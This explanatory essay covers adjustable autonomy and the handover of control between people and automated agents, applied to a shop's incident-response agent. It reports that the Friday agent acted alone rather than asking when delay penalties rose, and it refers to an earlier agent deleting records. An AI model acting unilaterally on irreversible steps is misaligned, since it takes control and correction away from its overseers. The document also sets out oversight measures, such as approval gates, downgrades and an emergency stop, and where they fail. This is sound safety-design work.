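The sequence stops as soon as someone decides, so the shop pays for extra storage only if both engineers fail to answer for two hours. The last step gives the decision to the agent, which is safe here only because the agent can then do nothing except throttle writes. If it could also delete records at that point, the strategy would repeat Friday's mistake with much worse consequences.

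### How long the agent should wait

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues estimate the quality of each decision-maker's choices, how soon each is likely to reply, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of postponing. Suppose the agent asks a person and takes the decision back after a time *T*. If the quality of their decisions stays constant, the expected value of this strategy is

∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × (*v*₁ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + (1 − *P*) × (*v*₂ − *W*(*T*))

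Here *v*₁ is the value of the person's decision and *v*₂ the value of the agent's. *W*(*t*) is the value lost by waiting until time *t*, *p*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at that time, and *P* is the chance of a reply before *T*. The first part covers every time the person might reply, and the second covers the case where they don't.

The agent should take the decision back when the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgement. In the earlier example of the full disk, the engineer's review prevented $15,000 of expected loss and the outage cost $400 a minute, so waiting is worthwhile if the agent expects a reply within about 37 minutes. Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. At those speeds, waiting would cost the shop $2,000 if the engineer is at a desk and $24,000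 if the engineer is out. By this calculation, the agent should wait only if the engineer is at a desk.

A time limit isn't always sensible, though. If each minute of waiting does the same harm, and a reply is as likely in the next minute as it was in the first, the expected harm from further waiting never changes. An agent that was right to start waiting is therefore right to continue. A limit makes sense when the harm is about to increase, or when a long silence suggests that nobody is there. Both are true for the shop, because waiting does almost no harm until eight o'clock and a great deal afterwards, and an engineer who has slept through an hour of paging will probably sleep through the next few minutes.

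Postponing the deadline helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. The extra time is unnecessary if the engineer is about to answer, and it doesn't help if nobody ever will. Scerri and colleagues prove that no single number of postponements is best for every situation. They still limited their agent, Friday, to three postponements per meeting, because each further delay annoyed people more.

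### What happened when the group used it

The new version of Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, a method for choosing the action with the best expected result across possible future events. Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays by itself.

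Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the four serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers were among the users, no second group used a different method at the same time, and a badly timed meeting does far less harm than a deleted database. People also adapted to the agents, with some coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late.

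The researchers found that three lines of code worked about as well as the whole decision process for choosing a presenter, a task whose circumstances varied little from week to week. An operator whose incidents follow a regular pattern could write down a sequence like the shop's instead of using a planner.

One result is a reason to worry about using the method for irreversible actions. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday first asked its user more often and then less often. When the penalty was very high, Friday acted alone rather than risk a slow reply, even though its own judgement was poor. Under this method, as under the approval-gate formula, a costly enough outage would lead the shop's agent to act without asking the engineer.

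Electric Elves addressed this by letting users forbid Friday to take certain actions in certain circumstances, such as acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, whatever the calculation recommended. The planner then avoided earlier steps that might lead to a situation where every option was forbidden. If the shop forbids unapproved deletion in the same way, the planner has to add storage or wake someone while there is still time.

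### Ten minutes of manual work

Authority can also move back to a person while the automation is working well. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether this makes people more attentive. Participants did three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, while automation monitored the engines.

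In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many faults took over. The control groups left the monitoring to the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than the control groups.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research papers, includes an early account of this work. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the failures before the manual period. Those who had worked by hand caught about 62% afterwards. Experienced pilots also improved, although they were better than the non-pilots from the start.

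The experiment was a poor test of which trigger works better. The second group took over only if they had caught fewer than 57% of the failures. The average was about 35%, so most of them probably fell below that threshold, and the two groups had nearly the same treatment.

The benefit also faded over the next half hour or so. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people worked by hand twice, with the second period starting 30 minutes after the first, and their detection rate stayed significantly higher than before. This suggests manual periods could help in long incidents. If the shop's agent spends three hours copying and checking data, the engineer could take over the checks for ten minutes in every half hour. Handling one incident a month by hand might help against skill decay, but it is unlikely to keep anyone alert until the next one.

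These failures were also faults the automation had missed. Getting better at noticing them won't necessarily make an engineer better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis that comes with graphs and a confident explanation.

### How much to automate, and for how long

An operator who lets authority change has to decide how much the agent does when it is in charge, and how much of the time it is in charge. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) varied both. People did a main control task and watched a gauge as a second task. The main task switched between manual work and a low, intermediate or high level of automation, which was active for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The researchers compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*,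 a dissertation that describes the same design, had 30 participants.

The level of automation mainly determined how well people did the main task and how well they understood it. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time that automation ran the main task mainly determined how heavy people's workload felt and how well they watched the gauge. They watched it better when automation ran the main task for longer.

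Choosing the best level of automation and the best share of time separately didn't produce the best combination. In the dissertation, batch processing, in which the person decides and the computer carries out the decisions, was the best level overall, but it did not do best at the share of time that was best on average.

For the shop, this means a longer turn for the agent could free the engineer to deal with other alerts. But changing the turn's length probably won't make up for giving the agent the wrong part of the job. If the engineer doesn't understand the fault because the agent did all the diagnosis, shortening the agent's turn from 60 minutes to 40 is unlikely to help much.

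### The cost of switching

Every change of control takes effort, because whoever takes over has to find out what has happened so far. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* gives this effort as the reason switching back and forth is a poor long-term strategy.

The evidence in Morrison's collection suggests that the harm from changing who has control depends on how often it changes. In one experiment, 24 people worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then worked by hand again. They did no worse after the automated period than before it.

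In another experiment, control changed more often. Automation could take over the steering for two minutes at a time, and people switched it on between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. The participant decided when to switch in half of the sessions, and the computer decided in the other half. The computer copied the timing of another participant's switches, so both conditions had the same number, and it gave a warning before each one. Performance was worse with more switches, but the drop seemed smaller when people controlled the switching themselves. These were early results, and people who were struggling may have switched more often, which would explain part of the pattern.

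A workload trigger can also come at a bad time, because it hands over a task when the person is busiest and has the least attention to spare for a handover. At the shop, an agent that offers to take over the diagnosis just as the engineer begins a failover could cause the mistake the offer is meant to prevent. The agent should wait until the failover has finished before offering, unless the engineer has asked for help.

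### Should the person control the switch?

Most people would probably prefer to decide for themselves when the agent takes over, and some evidence supports that preference. In Saghafian and colleagues' review, people with adaptable automation generally had better situation awareness and more trust in the system. The Army aviators who chose their handoffs also understood the situation better than those whose handoffs the software imposed.

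But the review also found that overall performance tended to be better when the machine controlled changes in the level of automation. People are cautious about making these changes. They may not see that they need help until it is too late, or may be too busy to work out how much help they need. One of the 14 studies found that neither arrangement could both give the best performance and preserve situation awareness.

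Fatigue makes people worse at asking for help. An experiment in Morrison's collection lasted 100 minutes and included two 20-minute periods in which people could hand over a steering task to automation. They used the automation for an average of 280 seconds in the first period and 168 in the second. That drop could be due to chance, because people differed a lot, but their average error in managing fuel more than doubled, from 522 to 1,178 gallons. In the second period, the people who were managing fuel worst seldom used the automation. An engineer who has been awake since two o'clock may likewise refuse help at six that they would have accepted at three.

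A hybrid arrangement could avoid some of these problems. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a system that changes its own level of automation by default but lets operators override it when they see a need and have time. The researchers compared it with fixed, adaptive and adaptable control in simulated robot-arm tasks and found that it improved performance.

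For irreversible actions, the shop could let the agent give up authority at any time but allow only an engineer to give it more. The exception would be holding actions that the shop has approved beforehand, such as throttling at half past seven. The shop would lose time when the agent gives up too much authority, but that is less serious than the data it could lose if the agent took too much.

In some emergencies, there isn't time to ask a person even a quick question. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that can take over the decision when time is critical. They considered this necessary for safety but doubted that people would simply accept it, so they asked participants to rate their trust in the automation. Acceptance matters because people may turn off a system they don't trust, as with the jet that pulls up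 by itself.

### Who is in charge now?

When authority passes between a person and the automation, people can lose track of who has it. Johnson warns that someone who doesn't expect the change may fail to take over because they think the automation is still handling the problem.

Suppose the agent throttles writes, hands the incident back to the shop's engineer and waits for instructions. The engineer logs in at twenty to eight, sees that writes are throttled and assumes the agent is also repairing the replica, so neither repairs it. It would be more dangerous if both believed they were in charge, because the engineer might fail over to the replica while the agent was restarting it.

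A clear display helps, but the system should also enforce what the display shows. The incident record could name one holder of control at a time, and the database could reject changes from anyone else. A handover to a person would take effect only when that person accepts it. Until then, the agent would keep watching and could still take its approved holding actions. An engineer would also need a way to take control immediately, since an agent that has stopped responding can't hand it over.

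### Google's automatic downgrade and emergency stop

Under Google's design, an agent earns the right over time to act alone on particular kinds of incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe nightly tests on recent real incidents, in which a fix counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right answer, so an agent that proposes a rollback has to name the right program and version.

An agent's authority can shrink during an incident. The agent can't change production directly, so it sends each request to a separate control program, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. The program also assesses the risk, taking into account recent releases, other incidents and the time of day. For example, moving traffic away from one group of machines may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous at a regional peak. If the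 agent asks to act alone (L3) and the program finds a high risk or an abnormal state, it downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

After a fix, AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and looks for another remedy. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission from every agent at once.

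An important strength of this design is that the agent doesn't have to recognise when a situation is beyond its ability, because a separate program checks for this using fixed rules. Another is that the automatic change only reduces the agent's authority, so a false alarm delays the work but doesn't let through an action that would otherwise have needed approval.

The main problem with a downgrade is that it calls in a person when the situation is least familiar. The engineer has probably had little recent practice, hasn't been following this incident and did not choose the handover. If the service can wait, a downgrade is still safer than letting the agent continue, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. The shop could make the downgrade safer by having the agent take an approved holding action first and include a specific reason in its request to the engineer, such as "the replica is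 nine hours behind" rather than "high risk".

Withdrawing L3 from every agent could also overwhelm the people who have to take over. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best-designed requests took 33 seconds each to review. At that rate, if a large outage produced 40 requests at once, a single engineer would need 22 minutes to review them all, and the urgent one might be last. Operators should decide beforehand which requests to review first and which agents can simply stop.

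Pausing the agent is also risky, because stopping a failover halfway could leave the shop with two databases that both accept orders, or with none that does. Each action therefore needs a known safe point at which it can stop, and engineers should test the pause button in rehearsals to see what state it leaves the system in. The check after each action, like the severity score in STRATUS, would miss a harmful deletion if it cleared the alert.

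Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no results for the downgrade or the Red Button. Their two figures for faster mitigation come from tools that help engineers with diagnosis. They don't report how often the control program downgrades a request, how quickly engineers respond, how often engineers refuse, or how many harmful actions the program let through at L3.

An operator who copies the design can collect these numbers from the start. Planted requests in rehearsals would again show whether engineers are checking the requests they approve. Someone also has to review a sample of the actions the agent took alone, to find the dangerous ones that the trigger misses.
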